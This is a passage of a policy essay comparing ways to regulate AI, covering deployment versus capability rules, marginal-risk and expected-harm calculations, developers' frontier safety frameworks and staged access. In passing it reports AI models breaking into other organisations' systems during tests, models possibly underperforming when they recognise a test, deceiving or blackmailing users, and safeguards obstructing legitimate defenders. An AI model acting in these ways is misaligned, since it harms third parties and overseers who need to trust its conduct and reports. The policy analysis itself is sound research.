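Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords or money. Someone might ask a model to write an email to an accounts clerk that mentions the clerk's current project and says an invoice is due today, with a link. The email is ordinary business if the link leads to the supplier's payment page, but fraud if it leads to a copy of that page that records passwords. The text is the same either way, and the model has no access to the page. If one such request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, a model that refused them all would turn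 away 999 honest users to stop one criminal. An email scanner can check the link against a list of fraudulent addresses, and it works equally well on emails that people write themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be at the places where attackers use a model's output.

Supporters of regulating by deployment risk argue that in biology and propaganda, harm usually depends on how people use a model's output. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, they say, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They make exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

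The argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse is weaker for agents than for chatbots. An agent that builds the copied web page, sends the emails and collects the passwords has all the context it needs to recognise a fraud. A careful criminal can divide the job among several models so that none has the full context, but this takes some skill. The company that hosts a model also has more information than a single conversation provides. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one account may have made hundreds of requests, which together can reveal the user's purpose, and they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or setting. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they don't consider safety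 training useless.

A harder objection is that if a model's safety depends on its context, nobody can assess its risk in contexts that nobody has thought of. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect advanced models to open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, which legislators will struggle to foresee.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose using tests as an early warning. Testers would build the most powerful attack they can, such as a program that researches a victim, writes them an email, takes over their account and hides the traces, so that others can prepare defences. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer has little incentive to look for dangers that it cannot fix in the model. This is sensible, but these are capability tests, and they give early warning only if someone runs them before the model is in wide use. Regulating by deployment risk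 in this way therefore needs some of the same testing that supporters of capability rules want.

### Counting only the added harm

Withholding a model protects nobody if a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built on this idea to propose six steps for assessing how much risk an open-weight model adds. Some of the 25 authors work for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with an interest in open models. They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse, with the following results as of early 2024.

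| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Faked sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers or governments look for flaws to exploit | People make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools exist; one bot made over 100,000 images |
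| 3. List existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Online platforms remove known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful use | Non-experts can do it more easily; documented victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models | The models run on a phone, so nobody can withdraw them |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and use them | Misuse will continue on anonymous or encrypted services |
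| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

The framework is useful because it can support a case against openness as well as for it. Kapoor and his co-authors also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. A study might show that a model can describe a dangerous pathogen, for example, without checking whether the same facts are on the internet. They judged those six studies insufficient to show that open models had added to the danger, but did not call them wrong. They admit that their framework cannot deal with unknown dangers and doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

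Newer evidence weakens the result for software flaws. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Google's threat researchers have since confirmed, with high confidence, the first documented case of attackers using an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw. The newsletter doesn't say whether the model was open-weight, so the finding about open models may still be right, but the exercise would need to be repeated before anyone relied on it.

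Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues generally favour it for dangers that existed before AI, but insist on absolute numbers, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. They also ask whether the baseline should be a world without AI, a world with today's models, or a world with the models that competitors will probably release next. If companies use the last baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

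### How small additions become large

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule forbids any release that raises the yearly chance of a certain attack by more than 1 percentage point. If each new model adds 0.6 points to the chance just before its release, every model passes, but ten releases raise the chance by 6 points, six times the limit for a single model. Mixtures of weak hormone disruptors raise the same problem.

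The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that developers could inadvertently release an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, most of which use a stable baseline to judge the risk that remains after precautions.

An obvious reply is to use a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from comparisons with a moving one, the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With a fixed baseline, the second model in the example would fail, because it and its predecessor together add 1.2 points. But blocking it may achieve little if a rival's equally capable model is already free to download. A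 regulator can use the moving baseline to judge what blocking one model would achieve, and the fixed baseline to see how far the danger has grown. A regulator who uses only the moving baseline may never notice that the total risk has become unacceptable.

Matching a competitor's lower standards can also add risk directly. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of users. If one company weakens its safeguards and another follows, the second company's users face a new danger. One company's lapse could also lead many others to lower their standards at once.

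The marginal approach is still influential. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) would require the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for those well below them. This is a sensible way to direct scarce testers to the models that might make the most difference. But the baseline moves as closed models improve, so an open model that would have needed the strictest checks one year may need very few the next. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm a model will eventually do.

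### What defenders lose

Most of the skills that help someone break into a computer also help someone secure it, so restricting those skills makes defense harder as well as costing money. Narayanan and Kapoor write that security specialists have generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them.

There is good evidence that AI helps defenders. Resilient Cyber reports that a Microsoft system combining several models found 16 new flaws in Windows networking software, four of them critical. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Hugging Face detected the July break-in with its own AI models. As the previous section described, safeguards on commercial models then hindered its staff when they needed help with the analysis.

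Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from equal access, though. Kapoor and his co-authors note that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. An attacker can also use a flaw as soon as they find it. When a defender finds one, someone has to write a fix, and thousands of hospitals and small firms have to install it, perhaps on machines that nobody has updated for years.

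The argument also does not carry over easily from software to biology. A software company can release a fix within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Greater access to models might help vaccine researchers too, but the benefit would come slowly, and people would die in the meantime.

Supporters of wide access can reply that these points favour giving defenders a head start, not keeping capable models from everyone. This is a good reply for software, where companies have begun to try giving defenders a head start. In biology the head start would have to be much longer, and no one knows whether a developer could maintain it.

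### Laws that already cover the use

Courts and regulators were dealing with discrimination, fraud and medical negligence long before chatbots existed. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should focus mainly on uses and their consequences. It notes that one model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. Each use raises different problems, with different laws and experts to address them. A single rule for the model has to ignore most of these differences, and usually relies on something like the model's size or training compute instead.

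Others with different politics reach a similar conclusion. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the conservative think tank AEI, preferred rules for specific applications to general precautionary ones. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They suspected that the real reason for talk of a slowdown might be the leading companies' finances rather than safety.

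But existing law can leave a gap in liability between the developer and the user. Wang and colleagues explain that courts seldom hold the maker of a general tool liable for harm it could not have foreseen, just as they do not blame telephone makers for crimes planned by telephone. American product law generally holds the supplier of a component liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the product. A company that retrains a model for its own purposes changes the component, and a court may then be unable to tell whose work caused the harm.

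The gap is widest when the danger comes from the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users can hardly detect, let alone correct, a model's tendency to deceive, and may be its victims. It would therefore make little sense to ask users to prevent a model from blackmailing them. Breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, but sector regulators have no obvious role while a developer is still testing a model internally.

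Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical properties when three conditions hold: rules on use are impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They mention biological weapons and loss of control as possible cases. This puts them closer to Anderljung and colleagues than the usual contrast between the two camps suggests. The two groups still disagree, mostly about how often those conditions hold.

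### Rules that catch the harmless

A capability rule will cover some models that never hurt anyone. For example, the developer of a large chatbot of ordinary ability would have to pay for tests that find nothing. Wang and colleagues give the example of climate models, which may need as much computing as a dangerous AI model. Their example is weaker because a rule confined to general-purpose models would not cover climate models.

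Advocates of regulating by deployment risk also worry about evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops regulates the use of recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation to get the traits they wanted, though these methods cause random mutations and may be just as risky or riskier. The comparison counts heavily against compute thresholds, since a developer can look for another way to make an equally capable model. It counts much less against capability tests, which resemble testing the crop itself, because the result doesn't depend on how the breeder produced it.

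Rules on use can also cover harmless uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance, education and similar opportunities, or the terms on which people get them. At least a dozen other states have seen bills with the same basic framework.

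Such paperwork may be reasonable for a bank that lets software decide who gets a loan. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, a "decision" could be any small choice on the way to the final one. A company that advertises a job on social media might have to assess its use of the site, because the site's software decides who sees the advertisement. It might also have to assess its use of a chatbot if an employee asked one to help write the job description.

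Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is flawed because they imagine a small business placing the advertisement, although by their own account the bill exempted small-business users. Their point still holds for a larger employer. They estimate that the United States may have five to ten frontier developers, but far more companies hire people. To use invented figures, a capability rule that cost each of ten developers $10 million would cost $100 million in total, while a use rule that cost each of 100,000 employers $5,000 would cost $500 million. A real comparison would also have to count the harm that each rule prevented. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the employers would have to answer technical questions that experts find difficult, and that some might give up on AI.

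A legislature could narrow the definition to the decision to hire or reject someone. That would exclude the job advertisement, but employers could then avoid the rules by letting software rank the applicants and having a manager approve the top ten without looking at the rest. Drafters use broad definitions partly to prevent this.

A better reply from supporters of sector law is that House Bill 1709 was a new statute covering AI in many sectors at once, which they are not asking for. A law against discrimination in hiring applies to an employer whatever tools it uses, and it doesn't require an assessment each time someone drafts an advertisement. The Texas bill is therefore a strong argument against broad duties to write assessments, but a weaker one against regulating use itself.

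### A hiring tool and a hacking model

Two cases show where the deployment view works well and where it needs help.

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool on a small, free model that is years behind the best. The tool reads applications and recommends whom to interview, but it wrongly rejects women 2 percentage points more often than equally qualified men. If 100,000 qualified women apply, about 2,000 lose an interview because of the difference.

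A capability rule would miss this because the model took little computing to train and would do badly on any test of hacking or biology. Testing the model alone for bias would help only a little, because the result also depends on the firm's instructions, the jobs and the applicants. An employment regulator can compare how the tool treats men and women in practice, and can hold the employer responsible without first deciding whether the model is advanced. The EU lists hiring among its high-risk uses. Rejected applicants rarely know why they failed, so the regulator may need the power to demand records, which is a reason to strengthen employment law regardless of the model's capability.

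The other case is a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and is available only to vetted security teams. A ban on every use would deprive defenders of the model. The deployment view would allow this limited release, because there are few users, the developer knows who they are, and their work may protect millions of people.

Anthropic tried something like this with its Mythos model, in a programme called Project Glasswing, with mixed early results. Resilient Cyber cites a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor. It also cites the company VulnCheck, which could directly link only one entry in the public catalogue of software flaws to the programme. That count was early and probably understates the benefit, since companies often fix a flaw before they publish it. A week later, Resilient Cyber reported that the security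 company XBOW had got comparable hacking ability from GPT-5.5, which anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use.

The leak shows how easily an estimate of exposure can prove wrong. A regulator who had approved the programme because it had few users would have been relying on a contractor's security. GPT-5.5's release gave attackers an alternative to Mythos, which reduced the marginal risk of another Mythos leak but also made the vetting less useful. If the two companies had each cited the other's model to justify wider access, they would have produced the kind of accumulation that critics of marginal risk fear.

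Vetted access can still be the right policy for such a model, but nobody would impose strict identity checks or inspect the contractors without first establishing that the model was unusually capable. The model's general ability determines how much protection this deployment needs, though a regulator could ignore it in the hiring case.

### Who has changed their mind since the incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform society, rather than as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They revised part of this position after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan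 (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing rather than wide deployment, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could improve at hacking.

These concessions are substantial because a theory that places most of the danger in deployment has trouble accounting for harm that occurs before deployment. They now also think that better agents might give attackers an advantage over defenders. This casts doubt on an assumption Kapoor and his co-authors made in 2024, when they found that automated flaw-finding posed low marginal risk.

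They still want society to identify specific dangers and defend against each one. They expect controlling agents, for example by restricting what the agents can access, to help more than trying to give them better aims. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they favour standards for how the companies run themselves. Those standards would cover activity inside the laboratory, which rules on customer use do not.

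In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) prefers by default to govern applications through each sector's existing laws. But he would also require developers to secure their training environments, monitor their agents and report serious incidents involving internal models. He cites recent incidents as a reason for better containment. He is more sceptical of pausing AI self-improvement, because he doubts that anyone can define what a pause would forbid.

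Other opponents of heavy regulation have moved less, at least in public. In September 2026, Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to ban superintelligence in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). This is weak evidence about their view of lesser duties, since someone can oppose a ban and still accept security rules. In November, Huddleston (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that policies preventing competitive open models from developing in the United States would damage the country's AI industry. The same month, Londoño (2026), also at Cato, called for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, which leaves room for some rules on developers.

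## Rules that combine capability with exposure

Chemicals law has a compromise between hazard and risk called the *generic risk approach*. Regulators restrict the most harmful classes of substance, such as carcinogens, wherever they can presume that many people will come into contact with them, such as in toys and other consumer goods. They don't have to estimate how much of a carcinogen a child would take in from a particular toy. If a factory uses the same substance in sealed equipment, regulators can assess that specific risk instead.

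Proposals for this approach usually exempt *essential uses*. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, a use is essential if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and there is no acceptable substitute. For example, asthma inhalers continued to use ozone-depleting propellants for years after hairsprays had stopped. How necessary a product is doesn't depend on how dangerous it is, so a rule with this exemption can allow a risky product while banning a fairly safe but trivial one.

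ChemSec wants the EU to use the generic approach for all the most harmful substances. Its main example is bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics in products from bicycle helmets to baby bottles. In 2006 EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It cut that figure about tenfold in 2015 and another 20,000-fold in 2023, when it concluded that consumers of all ages were at risk. ChemSec argues that bisphenol A should have been banned decades ago because there was concern about its toxicity and it was so widely used.

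If the newest figure is right, the 2006 limit allowed people about 200,000 times too much, which is a serious warning about relying on reference doses. But Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagrees with that figure and derived a limit about 1,000 times higher. ChemSec also says that the EU has never acted too early or too forcefully against a harmful chemical. That is hard to check because a needless ban leaves no victims to count, though it deprives people of useful products and may lead manufacturers to use a substitute that toxicologists know less about.

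The exemption creates its own problem because somebody has to decide what society needs. The governments resisting a ban on fludioxonil already say that farmers cannot do without it, and other users would soon make the same argument.

An AI version of the generic approach would restrict a short list of dangerous abilities wherever access is broad, through downloadable weights or a public chatbot, for example. It would exempt vetted users with a strong need, such as people who secure hospital software. Regulators would not have to forecast the number of attacks, but they would have to decide how capable a model must be before the restrictions apply.

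### Starting from an acceptable level of harm

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving that level from a risk threshold. Other industries state such thresholds as numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

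A company could apply a risk threshold directly. It would estimate the harm expected from a model, compare the estimate with the limit, and add safeguards until the model passed. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates for AI are too unreliable to settle decisions in this way. They prefer an indirect method with three steps:

1. A regulator or company sets the limit, for instance on the added likelihood of a biological attack.
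2. Experts build a *risk model*, a map of the pathways from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. They use the map to find the level of ability at which the harm would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check a model against it without estimating the whole risk each time.

Measuring both cyberattacks and biological attacks in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, makes a company less likely to tolerate far more harm from one than from the other by accident. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the result, that the risk is acceptable. The method also takes account of likelihood. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause great harm, and seldom how probable that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

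They concede that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that someone has to weigh harms against benefits. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them, and regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the thresholds. This is prudent while the estimates are so poor, but it weakens one of the advantages, because a company that may depart from its limit when other considerations seem more important can still persuade itself to release a model.

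### The expected-harm calculation

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out the second and third steps with actual numbers. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this with and without the AI model, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on the form of release. The factor is 1 for a public interface, higher for open weights, and lower for access limited to vetted customers.

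Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain attack, each success does $1 million of harm, and a new model raises the chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent. The expected harm rises from $20 million to $30 million, so the model adds $10 million through a public interface. Suppose also that the law allows an addition of at most $5 million. (All these figures are invented, including the exposure factors in the table.)

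| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access for vetted customers | 0.2 | $2 million | Yes |
| Public interface | 1 | $10 million | No |
| Open weights | 3 | $30 million | No |

The model is equally capable in all three rows, but only the gated release is lawful. That release would fail if impostors got through the identity checks often enough to push the factor above 0.5. It would also fail if new attackers raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, because the expected harm would then be $60 million, the addition $40 million, and the gated figure $8 million.

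### What the calculation gives for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of national infrastructure. They then estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the model in Project Glasswing, would add to these costs.

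Their evidence of its ability comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while the earlier models never did. For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and another 5,000 with it. They take the success rate of 60 per cent from the simulation and put the harm at $4 million per success:

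5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Adding up all ten kinds of attack gives these totals:

| Form of release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year. They take the figure from California's definition of a catastrophe, which applies to a single incident rather than a year's total. To bring a public interface below that level, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under open public access. The calculated total for vetted access is below the reference level, but they would accept that result only if independent audits confirmed that the vetting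 works.

Most of the inputs, apart from the total cost of cybercrime and the simulation results, are the researchers' own assumptions, which they call priors for illustration. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. Open weights get a factor of 2. For vetted access, the factors range from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would seldom pass an identity check, to 0.09 for government hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that a public interface exceeds $1 billion even if cybercrime costs just $100 billion a year.

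Most of the $67.9 billion total has little to do with the ability that the simulation measures. About $50 billion comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms, so a model that failed the simulated attack every time would still add $49.9 billion by this calculation. If the phishing figures are roughly right for weaker models too, a $1 billion limit would take ordinary chatbots off the market.

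The calculation also leaves out the help that defenders get from AI. Anterola and colleagues estimate that if defenders cancelled all the added harm from the simpler attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

The calculation also omits the possibility that existing attackers might get better, which makes the total too low. If 60 per cent of all 55,000 ransomware attempts on large companies succeeded, instead of 50 per cent of 50,000, the addition would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion. With errors this large in both directions, the totals are a poor basis for deciding whether to allow a release. They are more useful for deciding what auditors should measure, such as how many impostors pass the identity checks and how often monitoring misses an attack.

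Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack with a fixed amount of computing, a threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. To avoid reacting to a lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the statistical method they name, a single success is enough to meet that requirement, so one lucky run could still trigger the safeguards. The test can also miss a capable model. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of failing all ten attempts in the test. More attempts would make such misses rarer, and requiring at least two successes would prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards.

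### Why biology gives no number

A biological attack has several stages, from planning to release, and the attacker has to get through all of them. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If planning succeeds half the time and one of the laboratory stages succeeds once in 100 attempts, help with planning can at most double the attacker's overall chance of success. Help that raised the success rate of the laboratory stage to one in ten would multiply the overall chance by ten.

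Most of the evidence concerns knowledge rather than laboratory work. The best models score about 52 per cent on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22 per cent for experts. Testers have no agreed way to measure help with the later physical stages. An early trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with language models and plans made with the internet alone. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability.

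The lack of past cases is a more basic problem. Researchers can use breach reports and insurance claims to correct a bad estimate for cybercrime. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that any estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm would be guesses that no data could correct. Anterola and colleagues therefore give no figure for biology. They also warn against taking comfort from the difficulty of laboratory work, because automated equipment and AI design tools are making it easier.

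This result counts against any law that would require a numerical estimate of risk before restricting a model. Such a law could restrict models for their part in phishing but not in biological weapons, which could do far more harm. The generic risk approach avoids this problem because it requires only a judgement that the ability is serious and that access is broad.

### The companies' own thresholds

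Leading developers already combine a capability trigger with a decision about access. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It gives OpenAI's thresholds and DeepMind's earlier wording as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, who compared older versions of the DeepMind and Anthropic documents.

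| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help | A critical level, which version 3.0 put at help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No threshold |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts develop dangerous new ones | A critical level and, new in this version, a lower "tracked" level | One threshold for known weapons and another for new ones |
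| Consequence | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Safeguards, then a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards that the company plans to maintain, and published risk reports |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to expected harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's. A regulator that only required each company to follow its own policy would therefore enforce different rules for equally capable models.

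Once a model reaches one of DeepMind's capability levels, the company considers how widely it will release the model, how well the safeguards work, and what comparable models are already public. If similar models have few safeguards, DeepMind reasons that its release probably adds little risk. This moving baseline lets small additions of risk accumulate. For misuse, DeepMind requires this judgement only before external release, so it would not cover internal tests like those that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's rules on protecting model weights still apply to such tests.

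Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but every developer can say the same, so the argument supports a law that binds them all better than it supports weaker promises. Anthropic itself says that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

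Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" skilled teams, and the company admitted that many models already met it if read literally. The new version covers models that can replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need to recruit. This is clearer, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can change it after its models have arguably met it.

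OpenAI and Anthropic also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's requires progress at five times the normal rate for several months, and Anthropic's requires double the normal rate for a year. Anterola and colleagues show that the two are closer than they look. Three months at five times the normal rate adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 extra year of ordinary progress, and a year at double the rate adds 1 × 1 = 1. Mythos Preview was measured at about 2.7 times the earlier trend over 134 days. These thresholds do not depend on how a model is released, because the speed-up happens inside the company.

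### Giving access in stages

In 2026 OpenAI limited access to a model because of what it could do. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Partly for this reason, and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI slowed its work, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored.

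OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. Three days later, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released it to some organisations. The company limited this version to defensive uses to prevent misuse, and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, a programme that supports defenders.

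The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did before and after release. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided who got access, and it has said it will revise the framework.

A comparison from April suggests that thresholds matter less than they seem to. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy required nothing because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5. A company can be cautious without a threshold, but without one, outsiders have no commitment they can hold the company to.

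*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give decisions about access to public bodies. It sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Deliberately limited | Anyone, with open weights |
| Exploration | Substantial ability, below the frontier | Registration and identity checks that tighten as ability rises |
| Frontier | At or near the most advanced | Vetted organisations, with full records and no downloads |

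A model goes into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its ability, how independently it acts, how sensitive its field of use is, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by declaring it a teaching aid.

The top tier is far too broad. Taken literally, it would stop the public from using any chatbot near the frontier, even for homework or letters, although most of what such a model can do is harmless. The tier also moves with the frontier, so a model could become available to everyone just because a better one had appeared. OpenAI's approach to Astra was more precise because it held back particular functions rather than the whole model. Regulators cannot rely on that approach for open-weight models, because users can remove such limits.

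### Regulating the developer by size

A third option is to cover developers above a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. The duties would apply to everything the company does, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses models internally. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from publishing safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

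They compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates by size. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. Similarly, a thief might steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems, and rules about particular models would not cover either case.

Regulating companies also avoids some awkward definitions. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is hard because models keep changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its systems. They expect company spending to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would rarely have to adjust the spending threshold. They also expect start-ups to stay below it.

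Companies might try to avoid the spending trigger by splitting their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. That is convincing, but their trigger is also hard to define. It covers research aimed at building a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A large technology company would have to decide how much of its spending on data centres, chips and robotics serves that aim. This would lead to accounting disputes similar to those over what counts as training compute.

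The greater weakness is that a company's size measures neither hazard nor exposure. Suppose a company with a budget of $50 million retrains a published model until it is expert in virology, then publishes the weights. The law would not cover the company, although publishing the weights has the highest exposure factor of all. A company that spends $2 billion and offers its models only to vetted customers would have to comply in full. As the cost of any given ability falls, more developers will be able to build models with dangerous abilities while staying under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this danger and say they have no very good answer to it.

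They also mention a mixed trigger, which would cover a developer that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This would bring in some companies with smaller budgets, but not a developer whose only advanced model was like ESM3, which took about a hundredth of that compute, so regulators would still need a way to order tests of such models.

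## Who must prove what, and with what evidence

None of the triggers described so far, whether a capability test, an estimate of harm or a company's budget, determines who has to do the research or what happens if the results are inconclusive. These choices matter a great deal in chemicals law. American officials have long had to prove that a chemical is dangerous before they can take it off the market, while companies in the European Union have to submit safety data before they can sell one.

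### Four meanings of the burden of proof

People use "burden of proof" for several things. The *burden of producing data* is the duty to carry out studies, pay for them and hand over the results. The *burden of proof* in the strict sense falls on whoever loses if the evidence is too weak. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence has to be, such as "more likely than not". The *default* is what happens to the product while the evidence is inconclusive.

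In court, the party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is insufficient, because the judge has to decide the case. A regulator can postpone its decision, and the default in the meantime may favour the party with the burden. The makers of the fungicide boscalid had to show that it met the EU's criteria for pesticides, but it stayed on sale while EFSA waited more than five years for their data.

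### Two chemicals laws

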